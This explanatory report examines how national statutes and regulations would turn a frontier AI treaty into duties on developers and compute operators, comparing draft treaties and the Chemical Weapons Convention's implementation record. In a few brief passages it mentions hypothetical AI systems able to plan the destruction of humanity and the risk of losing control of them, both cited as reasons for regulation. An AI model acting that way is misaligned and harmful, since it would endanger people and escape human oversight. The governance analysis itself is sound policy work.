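# Minimum content of national laws implementing a frontier AI treaty

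## How a treaty between states reaches a private AI company

A frontier AI treaty would bind states to rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models. No such treaty is in force as of December 2026. The parties to one would be states, but private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train most of these models. Arms control, nuclear safety and anti-bribery law also have to reach private companies through treaties between states.

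A treaty creates duties that states owe to one another. Suppose a state promises that an international secretariat will learn of every very large AI training project on its territory, but a company runs one without the secretariat learning of it. The other parties then have a complaint against the state, but not against the company. Unless a domestic rule repeats the duty, a domestic court usually can't hold the company to it either. The implementing law, which consists of a national statute and regulations, turns the state's treaty obligations into duties on persons and companies.

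Whether a treaty binds a company without further legislation depends on the country's constitution. In the United Kingdom the government ratifies treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty imposes no duties on a company there until a statute implements it. The Dutch constitution lets some treaty provisions bind people directly once the government has published them. American courts enforce a treaty without further legislation only if they read it as "self-executing", and *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the standard example. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact a consulate. The Supreme Court held that this ruling did not bind the Texas courts, because the underlying treaties were not self-executing and Congress had passed no law to give it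 effect. The United States still owed Mexico the review, since a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty.

Even where treaty articles apply directly, they rarely specify who must file which form with which authority. A criminal court also cannot punish a company for an offence that no law has defined.

### One duty, from treaty article to company report

The duty to report a large training run serves as an example here. The figures are invented, and the actual drafts have their own wording. A training run is the computing process that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, such as the weeks of computation that produce a new version of Anthropic's Claude. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is a different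 unit, which measures hardware speed in operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s and doing useful work 40 per cent of the time, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to complete 10^26 FLOP.

Suppose a treaty article obliges each party to ensure that the secretariat learns of every training run above 10^26 FLOP. That figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation or hardware capacity above which a legal duty applies. If the rule counted only finished computation, the owner of the run just described would not have to report it on day 28 but would on day 30. If the rule counted planned computation, the report would be due before training began. The article may well let the parties choose which to count.

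Next, the statute must specify who reports. This could be the developer, the company or body that trains a model or decides how it is trained and released, as OpenAI does for GPT-6. It could also be the compute operator, which owns or operates the data centre or chip cluster, such as a cloud provider that rents 100,000 chips to a developer for two months. The developer knows what a training run is for, while the operator may know little more than how many chips ran and for how long. A statute can require both to report. It must also name a national authority (the domestic body that applies the law and reports to the treaty body), give that authority power to demand answers, and penalise silence or false statements.

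Parliaments usually leave the finer detail to regulations, which a minister or the authority can amend more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute. The regulations should set the method for counting FLOP, the deadline, and the secure channel for filing. They should also specify whether further training of last year's model is a new run or a continuation of the old one, which matters to a developer that wants to stay below the threshold.

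The company's report might then give the planned start date, the site, the expected total computation and the security arrangements. The authority compares this report with the compute operator's filing. If the developer declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the operator's records show the same 100,000 chips running for six weeks, which works out to roughly 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the authority has reason to ask questions. Afterwards the authority removes commercial secrets and sends a national declaration to the treaty body, the international organization or secretariat that the treaty sets up to receive reports, inspect or review.

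Unless the treaty provides otherwise, any follow-up also goes through the government, because the treaty body deals with the government and only the government's own authority can compel the company. Implementation can therefore fail even when no company has done anything wrong. If the statute passes but the regulations are never issued, a developer willing to report has no one to report to. If the authority receives every report but has no legal power to share confidential business information abroad, the state is in breach even though the companies have complied.

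### Where national laws come apart

Transposition means writing an international or EU obligation into national law. Two states can faithfully transpose the same article into different rules. If the treaty requires a report "promptly", one parliament may set a deadline of 72 hours and another 30 days, so the same developer faces two deadlines for the same kind of run.

Negotiators can limit such differences in two ways. Minimum harmonization sets a common floor that every state must meet and may exceed. If the treaty threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a cautious state could still require reports from 10^25 FLOP upwards. Maximum harmonization sets a common rule that states may neither weaken nor exceed, so the same state could not require a report on a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. How uniform the rules should be is already disputed in the EU and among the American states.

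Companies can respond to differences between national laws by jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing where to incorporate, train or release a model in order to fall under more lenient law. A developer with its staff and headquarters in a strict country might rent chips in a country with no reporting duty and start the training run remotely. A common minimum standard reduces what the developer can gain this way, but only among states that have joined the treaty and enforce it.

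Proposals for national laws on frontier AI draw on much the same stock of duties and powers:

- a licence or other authorization before training or release
- safety testing and independent evaluation
- reports on computing capacity and training runs
- notification of serious incidents
- access for inspectors
- protection for employees who report dangers
- penalties
- reach over companies and nationals acting abroad

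### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Several of these duties appear in the international statements of autumn 2026, but no state has yet made a binding commitment to enact any of them.

The broadest statement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". But testing becomes mandatory in law only when a legislature, or a body with delegated power, requires it, and the signatories did not commit to doing this. They ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also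 ask UN member states to consider founding an international body that would write standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and convene governments once models pass certain levels of capability. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote.

Some of those absentees joined the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, including France, and ten companies, and says the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands published a version a day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine states, now including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds "verification" to the urgent tasks.

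The Paris text reads more like a statute than the September call does. It refers to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, and the governments accept that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. They also commit to offering employees and others confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. This last commitment comes closest to a promise to legislate, since a government can hardly protect a private employee from dismissal or a lawsuit except by law. Some signatories may think their existing law is enough, and the declaration contains no deadline, ratification procedure or clause requiring a statute.

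In the United States, companies have made commitments directly to the President, without legislation. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Doing so would create a national rule that does not derive from a treaty.

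Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Secretary-General has no power to require states to act on either call.

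The other initiative is Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out. Its four parts would be human control of AI systems, openness about risks with quick incident reports, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. The announcement doesn't indicate that the compact would be a treaty. The plan also depends on governments that have so far kept their distance. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

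The American position is the harder of the two to work around because many of the leading developers are American. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. She replied that well-made rules build the trust that innovation depends on. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The change in Congress may help with domestic statutes more than with a treaty, because the President still conducts negotiations and a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

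### Treaty first, or statutes first

The chain described above assumes that the treaty comes before the statutes. The British government has chosen something close to this order. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated common international principles should precede a dedicated AI bill, for which the government has set no timetable. Under this approach, every parliament would start from the same text, which leaves less room for national laws to diverge, but it would also delay legislation. Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit of November 2027, and has conceded that the pace of the technology may force governments to begin on safeguards sooner. If a binding treaty followed, countries would still have to ratify it and legislate, and in most of them it would add nothing to a developer's duties until a national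 law took effect.

States could also start with national law instead of a treaty. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), written while the British government was preparing such a bill, argued that a well-designed national statute can itself govern conduct abroad. Other legislatures may copy it, and companies may follow one demanding market's rules everywhere because two sets of procedures cost more than one. The paper called this second mechanism a "London Effect", after the better-known Brussels effect. It proposed that the bill cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The regulator would otherwise rely on credible assurances from its counterparts abroad, and keep a power to act directly in emergencies.

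Such assurances have to be mutual, and Caputo and colleagues accept that no state can build that system alone. A treaty could come later, to record what the statutes already have in common and oblige each authority to accept the others' findings. This role for a treaty is an inference from their argument. The British half of the experiment has not taken place, because the bill has not arrived.

The EU legislated early, and its experience shows the main drawback of going first. In September 2026 the Commission's leadership had yet to decide whether to tighten its rules, since doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarizes. A treaty would ease that worry by binding competitors to the same minimum rules. But early statutes make a treaty harder to write when their definitions conflict. If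 one state counts each training run separately and another adds up all the computation that ever went into a model, negotiators have to choose one method, and developers that built their reporting systems around the other will lobby to keep it.

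## What draft AI treaties ask of national law

Research and campaign groups have drafted several treaties on frontier AI, none of which has legal force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest, with fifteen articles and a commentary. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Under the agreement, states would halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which may take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

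A related version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says at the start that its authors are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. Still, MIRI's numbers and deadlines are precise enough to show what orders a government would need the power to give a company.

### Training runs

Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. The 10^24 limit is low enough that Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. They put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. An implementing law would prohibit frontier training unless the treaty body authorized an exception for an activity it considered safe, such as medical technology. Other runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal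 with permission.

A company planning a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would need that permission. Before training begins, its government must report the run to the treaty body and give the body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must agree in writing before the company can start. The treaty body can later ask for copies of the model and order a pause. To carry this out, a statute would have to oblige the company to open its code and data to foreign officials, make it an offence to start without the inspectors' written agreement, and let the national authority enforce the treaty body's pause orders.

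The statute also couldn't fix the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, because the treaty body's director-general may change the thresholds at once if delay would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. That council initially consists of the United States and China, which can also amend the treaty by agreement. Other countries' laws would have to refer to whatever threshold applies at the time, so their parliaments would in effect let two foreign governments set part of their criminal law. Some constitutions may not permit this.

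### Chips and data centres

Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit to fit the training thresholds. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a cluster just below the limit could therefore complete a small training run unobserved, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

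Three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so the law would cover some university departments as well as cloud providers. Each state must place such clusters in declared facilities, send the treaty body a register of the chips, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until the treaty body has had its destruction certified.

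Article VII adds continuous on-site monitoring, which may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and the compute operator's declarations of what its chips are doing. If these methods can't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. One suggestion is that the US government could rely on its power to take private property for public use in return for compensation.

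Article V allows 120 days after entry into force to find, list and consolidate every cluster above the limit. But according to an appendix to the same paper, authorities would need about two years to register clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A state that followed the appendix's schedule would be in breach of the article for about twenty months. Parliaments would have to pass the reporting duty before ratification, because 120 days is hardly enough time to pass a bill, write its regulations and search for the chips.

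### Research, penalties and inspections

Better algorithms can substitute for computation, so Article VIII restricts research as well. It covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The treaty body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must ban. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

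This may be the hardest part to write into American law. The commentary cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private person, produces it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

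The draft's explicit instruction to legislate is in Article IX, which requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency that explains the research limits to researchers, penalises violations, and runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The penalties must be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and sufficient to deter, and states must amend their statutes where necessary to allow them. Read literally, the clause applies only to restricted research. A company that hides a cluster or starts an unapproved run would violate bans that Articles IV and V require states to impose, but the draft doesn't tell states to penalise those violations. Most legislatures would do so anyway, but a reluctant one could set a nominal fine and claim to have complied.

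Prosecutors would have trouble with the definitions too. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could prove that a half-trained model meets that definition. The draft avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption may work between governments, but in a criminal statute it would shift the burden of proof to the accused. A legislature would do better to make the unauthorized training run itself the offence.

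Article X would alter employment, contract and immigration law. States must ban retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits and prosecution, against people who report violations in good faith. Non-disclosure terms that limit such reports are void. States must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The protection extends to information given to "the coalition or a Party", a phrase that does not exclude foreign governments. Congress seems unlikely to accept this, since an engineer in San Francisco who sent Beijing evidence of a secret training run would be safe from prosecution at home.

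The same article gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site once the Executive Council has called an inspection, which it may do up to 20 times a year in any one country. The duty falls on the state, so the state is in breach if a company refuses entry and a judge takes three days to decide on a warrant. The statute would need a faster route to entry. Under Article XI, a government that receives a complaint from another party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, so the national authority would need the power to get answers from companies sooner than that.

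### What each state would decide for itself

The draft has no scale of penalties. One state could fine a company $100,000 for banned research while another imprisoned its directors for ten years, and both could call their penalties proportionate. In non-binding commentary, Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe and point to the prison terms in the 1946 Act.

The draft also sets no test for the domestic agency's independence. It gives the head of the treaty body a four-year term, renewable once, but does not require national law to give the head of the national agency a fixed term or protection from dismissal, or to bar that person from taking instructions from a minister who also promotes the AI industry.

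The rules on cross-border activity are more developed, though still incomplete. Article VIII(4) forbids states to assist banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. The stated aim is to cover activities split between countries, such as a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop the part on its own territory.

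But the paragraph deals with research, and it doesn't determine who acts first. A developer might be registered in Canada, have engineers in France and rent chips in Japan for a run of 10^23 FLOP. Article IV requires a report from the state that has the entity "within its jurisdiction", which the draft doesn't define. Canada could claim jurisdiction because of the registration, France because of the engineers and Japan because of the chips. All three could demand a report, or each could leave it to the others.

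Some of these omissions are normal. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The MIRI draft likewise defers many definitions to annexes. But annexes on chips and monitoring wouldn't settle which court tries a company.

### How other proposals divide the work

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier and shorter text, also sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. It would have states prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above the ceiling, with no exception for existing models, so anyone with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3 would be breaking the law. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running such models because they think it infeasible to stop them.

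The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total number of operations in whatever format the developer used. Read literally, the first definition would exclude a run that used only 16-bit arithmetic. Two states could therefore both write a threshold of 10^24 into law and disagree about whether the same company had exceeded it.

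*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, comes closest to the outline of a bill. It would turn several governments' existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. Others would need a second kind to build applications on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the model gains no significant new capability. Data centres and cloud providers would need a third kind above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or six times the MIRI limit), and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. If a developer built a prohibited capability, the regulator could revoke its licence and delete its systems, and the developer could face criminal proceedings. The brief is much more specific about sanctions than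 the MIRI draft, though it too gives no fine amounts or prison terms.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) has the clearest proposal for dealing with countries that fail to pass the required law. It starts with domestic rules for training runs of around 10^26 FLOP, which would tighten in phases. The rules would first require notice of a training run, then a risk assessment, and eventually prior approval. They would also move from reports on large data centres to audits, and from safety tests to a regulator's decision on release. An international agency would harmonize and monitor the national systems, and a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips, which would give governments a commercial reason to legislate. The threat would be weaker against the United States, which designs most of the chips, and against China if it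 can make enough of its own.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose auditing models, information security and company governance above a compute threshold. Under their proposal, a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it determined that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable (Existential Risk Observatory, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*). A national law would have to define "unacceptable" precisely enough for a court to review that decision. Present safety tests may not support such a definition. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

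| Proposal | Where duties begin | What national law would require of companies | Who could stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24; clusters above 16 H100s | Prior approval, chip registration, constant monitoring, no banned research | Treaty body; American or Chinese inspectors before the start |
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Proof of safeguards, such as audits and risk assessments | Each state, under emergency plans that it must test |
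| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP; data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | Licences for training, computing capacity and applications | Independent national regulator |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold | Audits of models, security and governance | Network of AI safety institutes |
| Belfield | About 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | Notice, later approval; security; data-centre audits; tests before release | National regulator, with an international agency monitoring it |

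The proposals differ most over who makes the decision on a particular model. ControlAI and Belfield leave it to a national regulator, so their statutes would resemble existing licensing laws. Scher and colleagues give it to foreign inspectors and an international body, which would require legislatures to accept far more. Miotti leaves states the most freedom, since Article XI lets them regulate below the thresholds and use criteria other than computation, an approach treaty drafters call minimum harmonization.

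### Objections and replies

One objection is that governments won't sign, partly because of American opposition to international rules. Article IV also requires outside access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters) and training processes, access of a kind that Chatham House argues China can't accept.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, but argue that it could appear once leaders understand the danger, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should justify a halt. They add that states can start with less. Their staged plan begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China on responsible AI development. In the second stage, the two governments would give each other advance notice of large training runs and yearly confidential information on their most consequential systems, excluding weights and algorithms. A statute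 for the second stage would need little more than a reporting duty and protection for commercial secrets.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could make more cooperation possible between the US and China by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are also hopeful that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

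In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States could regulate before seeking international coordination. They wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A common objection is that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic limits would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work, which neither paper measures.

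Algorithmic progress can make any fixed compute threshold too high, even if no developer deliberately stays below it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^23 in two years and 10^22 in a little over four, at which point a company could train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

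Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms, limit monitored runs to approved techniques, and let the treaty body lower the thresholds quickly. Miotti relies on a review at least once a year. National law has to keep up with either approach, so the threshold belongs in regulations, because one fixed in statute would be out of date within a year or two. The research limits are a weaker defence, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on algorithms, and Scher and colleagues accept that small projects would be hard to detect.

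The remaining objection is that a national regulator in a one-party state might never be able to use its powers against a favoured company. ControlAI's longer treaty plan, *A Narrow Path*, would let regulators close projects, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies, but it relies on their having adequate independence from political decisions. China, for example, could join the treaty and apply it faithfully at first. Ministries, a local government and a leading developer might then each ask for a small concession, such as leaving part of a training run out of a report or accepting a weak safety test. After enough of these concessions, the developer could be close to a prohibited system, and the regulator would either not know or have helped to hide it.

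During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Any government, not only China's, may be lenient with a company that it regards as a national champion.

A treaty could require national regulators to be competent and subject to outside checks, rather than independent. China's nuclear regulators sit within Party-led ministries, but IAEA inspectors work alongside them. For states that might undermine their own search for chips, Scher and colleagues similarly rely on foreign inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to catch what a national agency misses or conceals.

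These checks would work better for data centres than for research, where the domestic agency alone imposes the penalties. The United States and China could also each veto a challenge inspection of a suspected site on their own territory, because such inspections need the consent of every member of the Executive Council.

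## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a checklist for national laws and jurisdiction over nationals abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals it controls also have ordinary industrial uses, and private companies make most of them. The negotiators therefore required each party to pass national laws implementing the treaty. Since the 1990s, the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has tracked how many states comply with this requirement.

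### What Article VII requires

The OPCW's *Article VII* deals with jurisdiction in three clauses. Under clause 1(a), each party must prohibit natural persons (human beings) and legal persons (companies and other bodies) on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. The party must back this prohibition with penal law. Clause 1(b) forbids a party to permit such activity in any place under its control, which could include a military base abroad. Clause 1(c) requires each party to extend its penal law to such activity by its nationals anywhere in the world, but it mentions only natural persons.

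Each party must also set up a National Authority as its contact point, tell the OPCW what laws it has adopted, and give other parties legal assistance. The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) notes that penal legislation may use administrative sanctions as well as criminal ones, so a regulator's fine can be enough for a minor offence.

Since 2013 the OPCW's staff have judged national laws against seven "initial measures", which the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists:

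- definitions
- a control regime for chemicals, including reports on imports and exports
- prohibitions
- penalties
- application of the penal law abroad
- a legal basis for regulations
- a National Authority

These are the minimum for a country that has neither chemical weapons nor any plant it must declare. Countries with such plants need additional measures, including access for inspectors and protection of confidential information.

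### How many states have legislated

Few states were ready when the Convention took effect. By November 1998, only 40 of 119 parties had told the OPCW about their measures. Its staff considered 26 of the laws complete enough to work, and only 18 applied to nationals abroad. Five years later, 51 of 153 parties (33 per cent) reported laws covering all the key areas, according to the OPCW (2003).

That October the parties adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). States that had not yet passed the necessary laws had until November 2005 to do so, and were to set their own target dates for the steps before then. The OPCW would help with drafting and report on progress to every second meeting of its Executive Council.

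The plan made almost no difference at first. Spence's *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (2005) found that the number of states with full legislation had risen by one, to 52, by December 2004. Because new parties had joined, the share fell to 31 per cent. Governments gave the subject low priority or lacked the staff and money. When the deadline arrived, the parties acknowledged in the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005) that a "sizeable number" of states still had work to do, and gave them another year. The Executive Council would ask a state that sent no information to correct the situation, but the decision set no penalty for ignoring the request.

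By 2013, 107 parties had laws covering all the initial measures. This rose to 122 in 2018 (OPCW, 2019) and to 130 of 193, or 67 per cent, by 31 July 2025. The more often quoted figure for 2025, 166 parties or 86 per cent, includes 36 whose laws cover only some of the measures. The other 27 had adopted nothing or had not told the OPCW, although 25 of them had a draft at some stage.

Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that both totals had risen by only two in a year. The OPCW issues its overview every year, so a 2026 edition was due, but at that rate the totals would change little.

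It is hard to tell which measures produced the rise after 2004. The action plan brought deadlines, legal help and tables showing each state's progress to the others. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members to pass laws against the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Spence thought the resolution helped the OPCW's efforts, but any effect on the count took more than a year to appear. Part of the increase may also come from the new criteria of 2013, which replaced a test the parties considered obsolete.

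The drafting help probably mattered most in countries with few specialist lawyers. In Africa, the number of states with full legislation rose from 4 in 2004 to 25 of 52 in 2025. Wealth doesn't fully explain the differences between states, since Burundi and Kiribati now have full legislation and Iceland does not.

The states report these figures themselves. In 2025, 57 parties didn't answer the OPCW's request for an update, and most of them kept their earlier status. Some National Authorities don't know what other ministries have adopted. The count also leaves out prosecutions, so it doesn't show whether states apply the laws. Even a good statute does little when a government won't prosecute its own agents. Russia is among the states with full coverage, yet the British government holds Russian military intelligence officers responsible for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, an accusation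 Russia denies.

### The checklist in AI terms

No AI treaty has a comparable list, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the Chemical Weapons Convention's list. The middle column shows how many of the convention's 193 parties reported full coverage in July 2025.

| Initial measure | Parties with full coverage | Equivalent in an AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 139 to 148, depending on the term | Training run, developer, compute operator, method of counting FLOP |
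| Control regime | 133 to 136 for reports on chemical transfers | Reports on large training runs, clusters and chip transfers |
| Prohibitions | 153 for weapons, 140 for listed chemicals | No training above a set limit without permission |
| Penalties | 150 for weapons, 139 for listed chemicals | Sanctions for forbidden runs and for missing or false reports |
| Nationals abroad | 132 | Liability for citizens, and preferably companies, that train models elsewhere |
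| Basis for regulations | 142 | Power to change thresholds and forms without a new statute |
| National authority | 192 | A body that collects reports and deals with the treaty body |

Almost every party has named a national authority, because a government can usually do that without passing a law. Giving the authority duties is harder. According to the explanatory statement to India's bill, on the legal database Indian Kanoon, the authority would collect data, check declarations and coordinate inspections, and companies would have to register. An AI treaty body that counted only national contact points would, within a year or two, overestimate how fully parties had implemented the treaty.

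The Convention's lists of particular chemicals, called schedules, determine what companies must report, but its ban is wider. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. In 2003 the United Kingdom noted that national definitions must therefore cover the misuse of any toxic chemical, not just the listed ones.

An AI statute could likewise require reporting above a compute threshold and ban certain purposes at any scale. The ban would cover a small training run meant to produce a tool for attacking power grids, which a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss. However, purpose is harder to prove for AI, because a developer can plausibly say that a general-purpose model is for writing software, whereas a paint factory would struggle to explain a tonne of nerve-agent ingredients.

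National laws must also penalise companies that fail to declare their activities. In 2004, according to Spence, only 58 parties to the Convention did so. In the others, a company that failed to declare faced no penalty unless it had also broken another rule. Penalties must range from a modest fine for a late report to prison for a secret training run. Some early chemical weapons laws provided for life imprisonment for the worst offences.

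The power to make regulations would matter even more for AI than for chemicals, because a compute threshold soon becomes too high as algorithms improve. In November 2019 the parties added Novichok nerve agents, the type used in Salisbury, to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. The change took effect for every party on 7 June 2020. Five years later it applied in the national law of only 82 of the 193 parties, and another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW that they had.

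A state that copies the Convention's schedules of chemicals into its statute has to amend the statute whenever the schedules change. Kiribati's Act (available in the Pacific legal database PacLII) avoids this by defining the Convention to include any later amendments that bind the country.

The OPCW's checklist for legislators offers a compromise for countries whose constitutions don't allow automatic updates. The statute requires people and companies to report to the National Authority, and regulations set the thresholds.

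A country with no large data centres would still need all seven measures, since its citizens can train models on chips in other countries. The list omits incident reports and protection for employees, so an AI treaty would have to take those from other fields.

### Nationality jurisdiction and its gap for companies

International law allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and, through nationality jurisdiction, what its nationals do elsewhere. Nationality jurisdiction over individuals is uncontroversial, and the OPCW described it in 1998 as universally accepted. It is needed partly because many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. If those countries couldn't try them at home either, a citizen who committed a crime abroad and returned before being arrested would escape prosecution.

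Some states claim jurisdiction over their nationals abroad for only a few crimes, so an implementing law has to claim it explicitly. Sweden let its courts try chemical weapons crimes committed abroad by people of any nationality. States also differ on who counts as a national. Kiribati's Act, for example, includes anyone of Kiribati descent.

A state can make rules for its citizens abroad, but it can't enforce them there. Germany could forbid a German engineer in Singapore to work on an unauthorized training run, but German police couldn't arrest the engineer in Singapore. Germany would have to ask Singapore for extradition or wait for the engineer to come home.

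Clause 1(c) covers natural persons "as distinct from legal persons", in the OPCW's words. The 1998 note doesn't explain the choice, but two reasons are likely. Many legal systems had no criminal liability for companies when the text was finished in 1992, and Germany still relies on administrative fines. A company's nationality is also less certain than a person's. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, although Belgians held most of the shares and the business was in Spain. The case was about which government could bring a claim for the company's losses, but incorporation is also the usual starting point in criminal law.

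States may do more than the clause requires. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 also applies to acts abroad by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. Another party could leave such companies out and still satisfy every item on the OPCW's checklist.

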